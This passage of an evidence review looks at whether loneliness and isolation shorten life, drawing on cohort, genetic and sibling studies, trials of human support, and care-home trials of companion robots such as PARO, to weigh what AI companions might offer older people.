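The evidence is most consistent for mental health. In all three methods, loneliness was associated with more depression, self-harm and suicide attempts, and with less happiness and meaning in life. Isolation had consistent effects only on happiness and meaning. Depression also appeared to cause loneliness, so each may make the other worse.

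Hilliard and colleagues also found consistent evidence that loneliness harms general health. Lonely people had higher odds of multimorbidity, with an odds ratio of 1.73 within families, and they lost about one percentage point of healthy life per year. But both measures include mental illness, which could explain the whole effect. The genetic estimate for multimorbidity is also hard to believe. It implies that becoming lonely raises a person's chance of multimorbidity by 71 percentage points, whereas the ordinary comparison implies about 15. Hilliard and colleagues advise against reading much into the size of such estimates. The large gap may also mean that the genetic variants affect health in ways other than through loneliness.

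They found no consistent effect on any of the specific physical diseases they examined (coronary artery disease, heart failure, stroke and type 2 diabetes) or on raised blood pressure. Small effects remain possible. The intervals for coronary artery disease, for example, include a ratio of 1.14, the pooled ratio for loneliness and death in cohort studies.

The genetic estimates for mortality are too imprecise to be useful. The estimate for loneliness is compatible with anything from an 84% reduction in the death rate to a nearly tenfold increase. The sibling estimates are more informative. Within families, the ratio for loneliness fell only a little and the ratio for isolation rose. That rise would be unexpected if a bad childhood caused both isolation and early death.

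Illness is a likelier explanation for what remains. The death estimates for loneliness cover 332,507 people, but only 140,757 people in the whole sample answered questions about childhood adversity. The death models therefore cannot have used the study's fullest set of adjustments, which included adversity along with long-standing illness and disability. Siblings share much of their childhood, so the missing answers about adversity matter less in the sibling comparison, but an illness such as a stroke can affect one sibling and not the other. Foster and colleagues, who did adjust for illness, found a ratio of only 1.06.

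*Investigating the impact of loneliness and social isolation on health*, the team's earlier report by Hilliard, Beloe and colleagues, concluded that there was no evidence that isolation worsens general health, a category that included death. It reached this conclusion because the team accepted an effect as causal only if all three methods supported it, and the genetic estimate was too imprecise to support a causal effect. The headline of a Scientific American article by a member of the team, *Why loneliness and not social isolation may be making you sick*, fits the mental health results but not the results for death, where the sibling ratio was higher for isolation than for loneliness, although the two ratios use different scales.

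### Loneliness as a marker of disease

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reached a more skeptical conclusion about physical disease in *Observational and genetic evidence disagree*. They followed 476,100 UK Biobank members for a median of 12.2 years, and loneliness predicted 30 of the 56 diseases they examined. They had genetic data for 26 of the 30, and Mendelian randomization supported a possible causal effect for six: depression (odds ratio 5.55), substance abuse (4.46), hypothyroidism (2.48), asthma (2.48), sleep apnea (2.42) and hearing loss (2.04). For the other 20, including heart disease, stroke, diabetes and chronic lung disease, they suggest that loneliness is a marker of risk rather than a cause.

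That goes too far for some of the 20, because their results don't rule out an effect. The odds ratio for ischemic heart disease was 1.75, with an interval from 1.01 to 3.03, and it lost statistical significance only after a correction for testing many diseases at once. For chronic lung disease, the interval ran from 0.53 to 36.49.

Some of the six positive results are also doubtful. The genetic analysis suggested that loneliness causes hearing loss, and found no clear effect of hearing loss on loneliness after correction. One would expect the reverse, because hearing loss makes conversation difficult. Shared genes might explain the result better than loneliness damaging the ears. The depression result is the most secure of the six, since Hilliard and colleagues found the same effect.

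*Social isolation and 59 common health conditions* found no genetic support for an effect of isolation on any of nine diseases. It had no suitable genetic data for testing an effect on death.

### How company could affect survival

If loneliness or isolation shortens life, it must do so through some intermediate step, such as a hormonal change, a habit or a missed phone call. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an association runs through a proposed step. In its simplest form, researchers add the step to their model and see how far the hazard ratio falls. If adjusting for exercise lowers the ratio from 1.20 to 1.15, exercise accounts for a quarter of the excess hazard.

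These percentages are easy to overinterpret. A bad heart can stop someone both exercising and seeing friends, and exercise will then seem to explain the deaths of isolated people even if company has no effect on it. The shares for different steps also overlap. Liang and colleagues found that depressive symptoms accounted for 49% to 87% of the associations between loneliness and various diseases, and existing illnesses for 26% to 53%. Both could be pathways from loneliness to disease, but they could equally be reasons why people were lonely.

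Stress is the usual biological explanation. According to *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States*, loneliness activates the body's stress response, which raises levels of the hormone cortisol, promotes inflammation and damages blood vessels. *Beyond clinical risk* cites a meta-analysis of over 20,000 people that linked loneliness to higher levels of interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma proteomic signatures of social isolation and loneliness*, measured 2,920 blood proteins in 42,062 people. More than half of the proteins associated with loneliness or isolation also predicted cardiovascular disease, diabetes, stroke or death over the next 14 years. Their genetic analysis suggested that loneliness alters the levels of five proteins.

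However, researchers attribute only a small share of the associations to this pathway. Inflammatory markers accounted for 2% to 18% of the associations in Liang and colleagues' study of loneliness. In *Social Isolation Trajectories Spanning Childhood to Adulthood and Mortality Risk*, a Chinese study, a blood marker of kidney function accounted for 6.31% of the association between persistent isolation and death. Chronic stress should also raise blood pressure, but Hilliard and colleagues found that lonely people had slightly lower blood pressure than others, even within families.

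Sleep has less evidence behind it. Nesta cites a modest pooled correlation of 0.28 between loneliness and disturbed sleep, and either could cause the other. Liang and colleagues grouped sleep with diet, smoking, drinking and exercise. Together these health behaviors accounted for 5% to 47% of the associations with disease, but sleep's own share is unknown.

Lee, Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the association between loneliness and cardiovascular disease was accounted for by smoking and by physical activity. Among 13,073 Americans, physical activity accounted for 14.3% of the association and smoking for 4.8%. Among 8,311 South Koreans, activity accounted for only 1.3%, and smoking had no clear role. Loneliness was associated with a 15% to 31% higher rate of disease, depending on the adjustments, so even the American figure implies that making lonely people as active as everyone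 else would lower their rate by a few percent at most. Habits seem to matter more for isolation. In *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions*, they accounted for 32% to 59% of isolation's associations with eight outcomes, including death.

The largest single figure is for purpose in life, the sense that one's life has aims and direction. In *Loneliness predicts mortality risk via the erosion of purpose in life*, O'Súilleabháin, Kirwan and colleagues (2026) used data on 8,351 Americans with an average age of 68, of whom 1,191 died during 11 years of follow-up. Purpose accounted for an estimated 88% of the association between loneliness and death, mostly through changes in purpose over time. The result held when they adjusted for depression, isolation and neuroticism. The effect was much smaller when they tested loneliness as the step between low purpose and death.

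That makes purpose a serious candidate, but it doesn't show that restoring purpose would save lives. A man who learns that his cancer has returned may lose his plans for the future, and he is also likely to die sooner. If illness produces most of the link between loneliness and death, purpose may explain 88% of a link that was never causal.

Conversation also exercises memory and attention, and a sharper mind might help someone manage an illness. *Social Isolation, Not Loneliness, Is Linked to Faster Cognitive Decline*, an article from CogniFit, which sells brain training, describes a study in which loneliness accounted for only about 6% of isolation's effect on cognition. If so, stimulation might help even people who are not lonely. Yoneda and colleagues, however, found that loneliness, but not isolation, predicted severe cognitive impairment.

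Contact could also affect survival through practical help. Friends and relatives collect prescriptions, ask whether the pills are making someone dizzy, and drive people to appointments. *The impact of social isolation on physical and mental health*, a review of research on older people whose children have left home, cites evidence that isolation and loneliness make people less likely to take their medicines as prescribed. The review does not estimate how many deaths result from this.

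Someone may also notice a fall or a sudden illness. The best clue comes from *Social isolation and 59 common health conditions*, which separated deaths that occurred before any hospital admission, or on the first day of one, from illnesses that people survived for longer. Isolated people had 1.75 times the rate of these rapid deaths from circulatory disease and 1.47 times the rate from respiratory disease. Their rates of illnesses that were not rapidly fatal were at most 12% higher in any category. We would expect this if isolated people have heart attacks about as often as others but reach help later. They may also see doctors less often, so that a disease goes undiagnosed until it kills them.

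Living alone may do little harm if other people stay in touch. The review also describes a Japanese study in which people who were isolated and lived alone had a mortality ratio of 2.08. Those who lived alone without being isolated had a ratio of 0.81, although the interval (0.44 to 1.49) does not rule out some harm.

### Matching the pathways to machines

The table lists what each pathway would need. The matches are inferences from how the pathways are supposed to work, not trial results.

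| Pathway | What conversation could supply | What needs a sensor or an alert | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress and inflammation | Comfort or distraction, if the user finds the machine soothing | Tracking of heart rate or blood pressure | Help with the cause of the distress, such as debt or grief |
| Sleep | A bedtime routine, or company during a bad night | Detection of disturbed breathing | Diagnosis and treatment |
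| Smoking and activity | Encouragement, reminders and exercise sessions | Step counts | Somebody to walk with, or to visit |
| Purpose in life | Help with plans, or a doll to look after | Nothing obvious | Being needed by other people |
| Mental stimulation | Discussion, quizzes and reminiscence | Nothing obvious | Shared memories and group activities |
| Medicines and appointments | Reminders and simple explanations | A dispenser that registers a missed dose | Collecting prescriptions, driving to the clinic, changing a dose |
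| A fall or sudden illness | A question about how the user feels | Detection of a fall or of unusual stillness, and a call for help | Somebody to answer the call and come |

The most natural argument for an AI companion is that it could reduce stress or give its user a sense of purpose. Purpose would be the more valuable of the two if the 88% were causal, but a machine's contribution to it is also the most questionable. Looking after a doll shaped like a child may give someone a reason to get up in the morning. It is unknown whether that kind of purpose predicts survival, because the American study did not include questions about dolls.

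Conversation could make equipment for medicines and emergencies work better. A widower who enjoys chatting with a device may keep it plugged in and tell it that his chest hurts, whereas he might leave an alarm pendant in a drawer. A phone chatbot with no link to a carer could only tell him to call an ambulance, which would not help if he had lost consciousness.

Even a good sensor needs someone to respond to its alerts. If a man falls on a Friday evening and the alert goes to a welfare office that opens on Monday, he is no safer than he would be without the sensor. The number of people who can respond, and how quickly they arrive, may therefore affect survival more than how well the machine talks. If isolation kills mainly by delaying help, regular visits or calls from people should reduce deaths, which trials of human support can test directly.

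## Trials of human support that counted deaths

Researchers have run more than a hundred randomized trials that gave patients extra human support and then counted deaths. Patients seem to have lived longer when the support also helped them exercise, take their medicines or change other habits. Results conflict for support that offered only company or comfort. A talking device is unlikely to be better company than a person, so these trials suggest an upper limit on how much a machine's company could extend survival. That limit doesn't apply to alarms and medicine reminders.

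### The ENRICHD trial

A large American trial, Enhancing Recovery in Coronary Heart Disease Patients (ENRICHD), tested whether treating depression and low social support helps people survive after a heart attack. Eight clinical centers enrolled 2,481 people within 28 days of a heart attack (Berkman, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2003, *Effects of treating depression and low perceived social support on clinical events*). About 39% had depression alone, 26% had low social support alone and 34% had both (Washington University, 2003, *Treatment for depression in heart attack patients fails to improve survival*). The trial measured perceived support, a patient's own judgment of how much support other people offer, which is closer to loneliness than to a count of contacts, although the university calls low support "social isolation."

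Chance decided which patients received cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a counselor helps someone change the thoughts and habits that keep them unhappy. Sessions began a median of 17 days after the heart attack. Patients had a median of 11 individual sessions over six months, plus group sessions where possible. Counselors encouraged them to take up activities again, taught social skills and helped them draw on the people around them, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Enhancing Recovery in Coronary Heart Disease*. The most depressed patients, and those who did not improve, could also take an antidepressant. The comparison group received usual medical care, and both groups got written information about heart disease, as NHLBI's *Study of Heart Disease Patients Treated for Depression and Low Social Support* explains. (NHLBI, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute,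 funded the trial.)

After six months, support scores had risen by 5.1 points among poorly supported patients who had therapy and by 3.4 points among those who had usual care. The difference of 1.7 points is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. This extra support made no visible difference to survival. After an average of 29 months, 75.8% of the therapy group and 75.9% of the usual care group had survived without a second heart attack. The hazard ratio for death or a second heart attack was 1.01, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.18. Patients with low support did no better with therapy than without it.

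The investigators favored the explanation that support differed little between the groups. Patients under usual care improved two-thirds as much as those in therapy. By six months many usual care patients were taking psychiatric drugs, and nearly half said they had learned the skills that this kind of therapy teaches. Suppose, for illustration, that low support doubles the rate of deaths and heart attacks, and that therapy restores normal support to one more patient in five than usual care does. The average rate would then fall from 2.0 to 1.8 times that of well-supported patients, a ratio of 0.90. ENRICHD's confidence interval includes 0.90, so the trial could easily have missed such a benefit.

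The therapy may also have started too late. Half of the deaths and second heart attacks happened in the first six months, and two-thirds of those in the first three, when many patients had completed only a few sessions. But the other half happened after the course was over. If therapy had cut only these later events by a fifth, the overall ratio would again have been about 0.90, so the result does not exclude a delayed benefit either.

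The therapy may instead have treated the wrong problem. Wellbery, in *Tips from Other Journals*, notes that reversing depression or low support may have little or no effect on the underlying disease. Low support could be a sign of poverty or poor health, which kill people in other ways. It could also matter mainly because isolated people get help late in an emergency, which counseling would not change.

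ENRICHD also shows why studies without a comparison group are hard to interpret. If the team had followed only the treated patients, it would have attributed the whole 5.1-point gain to therapy, which is three times the difference between the two groups.

### Pooled trials in medical patients

Smith, Workman and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of psychosocial support interventions on survival*, combined 106 randomized trials covering 40,280 patients. About 42% of the trials concerned cardiovascular disease and 36% cancer. The programs included support groups, nurse visits and telephone calls, and averaged 15 sessions of 83 minutes over seven and a half months. Smith and colleagues left out programs that provided only information or only one-to-one psychotherapy.

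In the 87 trials that counted deaths up to a fixed date, patients who received support had 1.20 times the odds of survival (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.31). On average, about 8% of patients died in such trials. At that death rate, an odds ratio of 1.20 means support prevents about 13 deaths per 1,000 patients.

The benefit came from programs that worked on health behavior. In 31 trials of programs that helped motivate patients to exercise, keep to their treatment or change other habits, the odds ratio was 1.35 (1.20 to 1.52). In 56 trials that concentrated on social or emotional support, it was 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16). Smith and colleagues made this comparison because the paper's reviewers suggested it, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. They also calculate that about 20 patients need behavioral support to prevent one death. That would be right if about a quarter of patients would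 die without the support, but at the average death rate of 8% in these trials, the number is about 50.

A second set of 22 trials, three of which are also among the 87, recorded how long patients lived. Smith and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 1.29 for these, inverted so that a number above 1 means longer survival. The table reverses this, so a number below 1 means a lower death rate with support.

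| Trials | Number | Death rate with support, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All trials with survival times | 22 | 0.78 (0.67–0.89) |
| Comparison group had usual care only | 14 | 0.72 (0.62–0.85) |
| Comparison group also had health information or classes | 8 | 0.88 (0.71–1.09) |
| Fewer than 0.5% of patients died each month | 11 | 0.61 (0.51–0.73) |
| At least 0.5% of patients died each month | 9 | 0.88 (0.75–1.05) |

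Eighteen of these 22 trials focused on social or emotional support, which had shown no benefit in the other group of trials. Perhaps emotional support takes longer to work. The trials with survival times offered twice as many sessions as the rest and followed patients for about five and a half years after the program, compared with 16 months. Over a third of their patients died, which made an effect easier to detect. But these trials were also older on average, and in one of three analyses the trials with more signs of bias reported larger benefits. It is not possible to tell from the pooled data which explanation is right.

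Almost all the patients knew which group they were in. This can't change whether a researcher records a death, but a woman who believes her support group will help may keep more hospital appointments. Health classes also raise expectations and provide attention, which may be why support had a smaller advantage over classes than over usual care. Alternatively, the information in the classes may have lengthened lives. In either case, better results with a companion device than with usual care wouldn't prove that companionship was responsible, because a leaflet and a weekly class might have done as well.

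The weaker result in sicker patients also matters, because many recipients of companion devices are frail. The trials' patients were 57 on average, and many probably already had enough company. Smith and colleagues could not check this, because too few trials reported how much support patients already had. If support mainly helps people who lack it, the averages could understate its benefit to an isolated 80-year-old, but they could also overstate it if that person is frail.

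Smith and colleagues also found that programs that improved patients' psychological or social scores did not have larger effects on survival. The analysis included only 21 trials and could have missed a real relationship, but its result does not support using a loneliness score as a surrogate for survival.

Most of the programs offered a different kind of relationship from those in the cohort studies. People who lived longer in the cohorts had spouses, friends and relatives, often for many years. Only 10 of the 106 trials drew substantially on existing relationships, while 67 introduced patients to people they did not know. Holt-Lunstad, Layton and colleagues (2022) raise this problem in *Science into Practice* and also note that most programs were short compared with the time that relationships and diseases take to develop. A few months with a support group may therefore be a poor test of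 how marriage affects survival. People also have no existing relationship with a newly delivered robot.

Taken individually, 96 of the 106 trials found no statistically significant effect. *Effects of Social Support Interventions on Medical Patient Survival* (Illinykh-Bair and Smith, 2026) pooled 14 trials without random assignment, covering 39,493 patients, and found no statistically significant benefit.

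### Psychological support in cancer

Cancer researchers have argued for decades about whether support reduces deaths. Mirosevic, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Not just another meta‐analysis*, counted eight earlier meta-analyses with widely differing conclusions. Their own meta-analysis of 12 trials found that patients who received support died at 0.71 times the rate of those who did not.

*Psychosocial interventions indicate prolonged survival in cancer patients* (2026) covers 32 trials with 5,704 patients and reports a hazard ratio of 0.80 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.90). In the 16 trials with suitable data, support added an estimated 3.9 months to median survival, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.7 months to a gain of 8.5. The average trial had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect, which helps explain why individual trials disagreed so often. The analysis still found a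 survival benefit overall when it was repeated with many of the choices earlier reviewers had made about which trials to include and how to combine them.

The confidence interval describes the average effect across trials, while the prediction interval, 0.49 to 1.29, describes where the true effect of a new, similar program would probably fall. A hospital that starts a program could therefore see its patients' death rate fall by about half or rise by 29%. Some of that spread presumably reflects differences between programs. The most common components were education, cognitive behavioral methods, the expression of emotion and group support, often in combination, so the result cannot be attributed to companionship.

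*Psychological intervention improves quality of life in patients with early-stage cancer* found no effect on survival in 14 studies with 2,683 patients (hazard ratio 1.01, interval 0.95 to 1.07). The interval looks too narrow, because with two groups of equal size, such precision would normally require more than 4,000 deaths, more than the number of patients. The result is still evidence against a large benefit in early cancer, and it fits poorly with Smith and colleagues' finding that support works better in patients who are less ill.

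The heart and cancer trials make it plausible that structured help, particularly with treatment and habits, lengthens some patients' lives. They do not establish that company alone does so. ElliQ's exercise sessions and medicine reminders are closer to the more successful programs than its small talk is, but a reminder from a machine may not motivate people as a nurse or a fellow patient can.

### What human contact does to loneliness

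Human support has a clearer effect on loneliness than on survival. Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, tested telephone calls among 240 clients of Meals on Wheels in Central Texas during the summer of 2020. The clients were 69 on average, and more than half lived alone. Sixteen callers aged 17 to 23, nearly all college students, were trained for an hour to listen and to ask about whatever the client brought up. They called on five days in the first week and then two to five times a week, as each client preferred, and most clients chose to keep all five calls.

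After four weeks, average loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9 had fallen from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who received calls, and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who did not. The groups then differed by 1.1 points (0.5 to 1.7), about half a standard deviation. Depression and anxiety also fell. A second loneliness questionnaire, which measures what people think of their relationships more than how they feel, showed no clear effect. Clients' social networks did not grow either, so the calls relieved loneliness without adding to their contact with friends and family.

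The comparison group got no calls, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit came from the callers' empathy or just from getting a phone call. Thirteen people in the call group were lost to follow-up, against one in the comparison group, and nobody measured whether the benefit lasted. The callers also passed on information that could matter for survival. On 34 occasions they told Meals on Wheels staff about a problem, such as a concern about food, money or safety, and the staff then contacted the client.

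*Using information and communication technology learnings to alleviate social isolation* describes a randomized trial in which volunteers were supposed to telephone older people for 20 minutes a week over 10 weeks. The trial found no difference in loneliness, but so many volunteers dropped out that many people did not get regular calls. A machine has an advantage here because it can keep calling on schedule.

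*Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of calls matters among 1,151 lonely people in Hong Kong, aged 65 and over, who lived alone on low incomes without home internet. Older volunteers made eight half-hour calls to every participant over four weeks. Some volunteers helped people plan rewarding activities, others taught mindfulness, and a third group just chatted. Over the following year, both kinds of structured call reduced loneliness by about 0.7 points more than friendly chat did on a scale from 20 to 80, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. This difference is uncertain because 61% of participants had dropped out by 12 months, and it disappeared when the analysis included only people who had completed their assigned program.

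The people who received friendly chat also became less lonely. Their average score fell by nearly 3 points, from 51.5 at the start to about 48.8 across the later assessments. Hyodol users' scores fell by 2.7 points on a scale with the same range. Neither study shows how much of the drop the calls or the doll caused, because neither had an untreated group, and Hong Kong lifted its pandemic restrictions during the trial. Tang and colleagues treated 2.86 points as the smallest improvement that matters to a person, so the average drop among Hyodol users would be just too small even if the doll had caused all of it.

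Structured calls also had a small effect on isolation. Six months after the trial began, people who had received them scored about one point higher on a 30-point measure of social networks than people who had received friendly chat. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* concludes that services should specify what happens during a call instead of treating the number of calls as the intervention. For an AI companion, the equivalent would be helping a user arrange lunch with a neighbor as well as making conversation.

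The largest summary of such programs is *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 280 studies covering people of all ages. In its 122 randomized trials, programs reduced loneliness by half a standard deviation (interval 0.39 to 0.60), and psychological treatments appeared to work best. In *What works to reduce loneliness*, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) also found the largest reduction for psychological programs, at 0.79, compared with 0.50 for programs based on social interaction and 0.34 for social support.

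The 280-study review rated the certainty of its evidence as low or very low. Participants generally know whether they are getting help, and they report their own loneliness, so some may give the answer they think researchers want. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The review found similar effects one to six months after programs ended, but *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, which pooled 16 randomized trials, found no significant effect at follow-up.

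Half a standard deviation, the improvement that the students in Kahlon and colleagues' trial produced, is a reasonable benchmark for a companion device tested against no treatment. To show that it offered more than attention, a device would have to outperform a friendly caller. In that comparison, even trained volunteers with a structured program did only a tenth of a standard deviation better.

The possible effect on mortality depends just as heavily on the comparison. Kahlon and colleagues' difference of 1.1 points equals nearly two points on the ten-point scale that Yoneda and colleagues used. At 5% per point, the death rate would fall by 8% or 9% if loneliness causes the whole association and the improvement lasts for years. The extra benefit of structured calls over friendly chat in Hong Kong would lower it by about 0.6%. None of the loneliness trials was designed to detect either change.

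## Trials of robots in care homes

Researchers have tested robots more in care homes than in private homes. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026), a review of 34 randomized trials, found 14 in nursing homes and only two in people's own homes or the community. Most of the care-home trials enrolled people with dementia and measured agitation or mood. Residents paid more attention to a robot seal than to the same seal switched off, but it is unclear whether the working seal also calmed or cheered them more. Few trials measured loneliness, and none was designed to detect an effect on mortality.

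### PARO and its users

The robot in most of these trials is PARO, which looks like a baby harp seal. It is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg, about as much as a newborn baby. PARO moves its flippers and head, blinks, and makes sounds like a seal pup's, but it cannot crawl or speak. It has sensors for touch, light, sound and posture, and it treats stroking as a reward and hitting as a punishment (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021, *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*). It also learns the name its users give it. AIST, a Japanese government research institute, developed PARO, and American regulators classify it as a medical device.

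Sessions usually last between 10 minutes and an hour, and most programs run for one to three months. In a group session, a therapist or carer passes PARO around, encourages people to stroke it and keeps the conversation going. In an individual session, someone may hand it to the resident and leave. Group sessions also give residents contact with the leader and one another, so any benefit may come from that contact rather than from the robot.

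Trials usually focus on dementia, partly because it is so common in care homes. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that at least half of residents in Australia, the United States and Britain have dementia, and that more than half of those have symptoms such as agitation that staff find hard to manage. Doctors often treat these symptoms first with psychiatric drugs, although the benefits are uncertain. Visits from live animals can help, but some residents have allergies or fear animals, and somebody has to look after the animal.

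Lu and colleagues also cite research linking antipsychotic drugs to higher mortality. A robot that allowed doctors to prescribe fewer of these drugs might therefore lengthen lives even if it did not relieve loneliness. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, found three robot trials that measured drug use. One reported lower doses of drugs for behavior and pain with PARO, and the other two found no significant difference in the number of medicines.

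### Early trials with dogs, toys and bingo

*Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared a living dog with AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. The researchers divided 38 residents of three homes in St. Louis into three groups (ABC News, 2008). For eight weeks, one group had a weekly half-hour visit from Sparky, a trained therapy dog, another had the same visits from AIBO, and the third had no visits. Marian Banks brought the dogs but did not interact with the residents.

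Residents visited by either the robotic dog or the living dog became less lonely than those who had no visits, and the two dogs worked about equally well. Residents became attached to both dogs, but their attachment did not predict how much their loneliness fell. Some of the benefit might have come from having a visit to look forward to, since the group without visits had nothing in their place.

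*The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013) reported a trial of PARO with 40 residents of a care home in Auckland. Half attended hour-long sessions twice a week for 12 weeks, while the others went to the home's normal activities, such as crafts, films and bingo. Loneliness fell significantly in the PARO group compared with the other group. Residents also talked to and touched PARO more than they did the home's resident dog, and more of them joined in conversations about PARO.

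The comparison group in the Auckland trial also had activities, but it may have had less conversation. Staff led the sessions with PARO, the robot seal, and had topics ready in case conversation slowed. Residents may have become less lonely because they enjoyed the seal, or because they spent two hours a week talking to their neighbors about it.

A Spanish trial came closer to isolating the robot's contribution. In *Social robots in advanced dementia* (2015), Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues randomly assigned living units in a nursing home to therapy sessions with or without robots, held twice a week for three months. In the first phase, 33 residents had sessions with PARO, 30 with a small humanoid robot called NAO, and 38 with no robot. After a nine-month break, a second phase compared PARO (42 residents) with a dog (36) and conventional therapy (32).

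Apathy fell more with either robot than with conventional therapy in the first phase, but residents who used PARO became more irritable in both phases, according to the review *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*. Their scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire also rose in the second phase. Higher scores on that questionnaire mean a worse quality of life, so this result counts against PARO, although the review lists it as a benefit.

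*Therapeutic effects of dog visits in nursing homes for the elderly* (Thodberg, Sørensen and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial with 100 residents of four Danish nursing homes. Each resident had 12 short visits over six weeks from a person who brought a dog, PARO or a soft toy cat. Because every resident had a human visitor, the trial could compare the dog, PARO and the toy cat but could not show whether the visits themselves helped.

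Residents touched, looked at and talked to the dog and PARO more than the toy cat. But the dog kept their attention better over the visits than PARO or the cat did, according to Thodberg's university, Aarhus. Abbott and colleagues found no evidence from this trial that PARO improved depression or sleep.

### The same seal, switched off

Moyle and colleagues ran the largest PARO trial, which included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned nine homes to PARO, ten to PARO with its robotic features disabled, and nine to usual care. Randomizing whole homes, known as cluster randomization, kept residents in one group from coming across another group's PARO.

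A research assistant brought the seal to each resident on three afternoons a week for ten weeks, read out a short introduction, and left the resident alone with it for 15 minutes. Residents were 85 on average, and most had severe dementia. The researchers filmed them before and during some sessions and measured how long the residents looked at the seal, spoke to it, smiled or seemed agitated. They also filmed residents who received usual care.

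The switched-off seal is an active control. It has the same shape, weight and feel as the robot, and someone brings it just as often. The total benefit of PARO can therefore be split in two:

PARO compared with usual care = (toy compared with usual care) + (PARO compared with toy)

The first part is the effect of having something soft to hold and someone to bring it, and the second is the effect of the robot's movements and sounds. The table shows the average results over the ten weeks, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean improvement. Rounding causes a small discrepancy in the sums.

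| Measured on video | PARO compared with usual care | Toy compared with usual care | PARO compared with toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) |
| Less time without visible emotion | 3.09 (0.45 to 5.72) | 3.58 (1.26 to 5.91) | −0.50 (−2.86 to 1.86) |
| Less agitation | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) |

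PARO did slightly better than usual care on all three measures, by no more than a fifth of a standard deviation. None of the differences between PARO and the soft toy was statistically significant. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be a reasonable choice when money is short.

The trial did not show that the toy and the robot are equally good, though that advice is sensible for a care home on a tight budget. PARO's movements and sounds accounted for about 70% of its estimated advantage over usual care for pleasure and about 40% for agitation, with the rest coming from the toy and the visit. The intervals are too wide to be confident about either split. The toy was as good as the robot only at reducing the time residents showed no emotion, and even there the interval allows for a modest difference.

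PARO was clearly better than the toy at holding residents' attention. They looked at it for longer, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and talked to it somewhat more. This could matter for people who otherwise spent much of the afternoon sitting, wandering or asleep. The trial did not measure whether they felt less lonely.

Care staff also rated agitation over the previous two weeks, and their ratings did not differ between the groups. PARO may have calmed people for 15 minutes without changing the rest of their day. The ratings could also have missed a real effect, because many staff did not complete the questionnaire and the reported average changes cover only 209 residents.

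### How long the interest lasts

The videos showed a novelty effect. In the first week, PARO raised pleasure by 6.6 points more than usual care did, but the difference fell to 4.1 points in the fifth week and 2.2 in the tenth. PARO also raised pleasure much more than the toy did in the first week, but by the fifth the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Residents also spent less time looking at both PARO and the toy as the weeks passed. The gap between the two narrowed only slightly, from 13.8 points in the first week to 12.3 in the tenth. PARO therefore still interested residents more than the toy did after ten weeks, even though it gave them less pleasure than at first. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found no lasting benefit to mood or agitation.

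PARO's benefit for pleasure was about three times as large in the first week as in the tenth, so a one-week trial would have overstated how well the benefit lasted. People who receive a companion robot from a public program may keep it for years, and a ten-week trial cannot show how they will feel about it by then. In the interviews and observations that Abbott and colleagues reviewed, some residents lost interest as the robot became part of their routine, while others disliked it at first and later warmed to it.

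Some residents never wanted the robot seal PARO because they found it too heavy, too mechanical or boring. Moyle and colleagues recorded more anger in the PARO group than under usual care in the first and fifth weeks. In video recordings, a few residents seemed angry about being interrupted, about other people handling PARO, or about having it taken away. Homes can avoid some of these problems by offering the robot only to people who like it, but trials that exclude people who dislike it will overstate the benefit of giving one to everyone.

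### More sessions with less help from staff

In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) tested sessions that residents could mostly run themselves, because a robot saves little labor if staff have to run its sessions. The trial was in six Japanese group homes, where people with dementia live together in small units. Staff put PARO on a table in the common room for an hour, announced that it was there, and otherwise stepped in only if someone needed help reaching it or was keeping it from the others. Four or five participants shared each robot.

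Homes were randomly assigned to hold one or three robot sessions a week for a month. The analysis covered 85 residents, 53 in the once-weekly group and 32 in the three-times-weekly group. Staff rated the severity of 12 symptoms, including agitation, anxiety and apathy, and how much each one burdened the staff themselves.

The burden score fell from 5.8 to 3.0 in homes with three sessions and rose from 9.5 to 10.0 in homes with one. After adjustment, the difference was 3.3 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3) on a scale that runs to 60. Symptom severity also improved more with three sessions, by 2.0 points out of 36, but the interval (−0.1 to 4.1) included zero. Inoue and colleagues call this improvement clinically meaningful and attribute its lack of statistical significance to the size of the trial. They had planned for 147 participants but stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19.

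The trial had no group without PARO, so it can show only whether three sessions a week were better than one. Inoue and colleagues left one out because they considered PARO's effectiveness well established, a view the Australian results hardly justify. Staff also knew how often their home used the robot and may have expected more from three sessions. With only six homes, a new manager or a difficult month in one could have produced much of the difference. The two groups were also quite different at the start, with higher scores for both symptoms and burden in the once-weekly homes.

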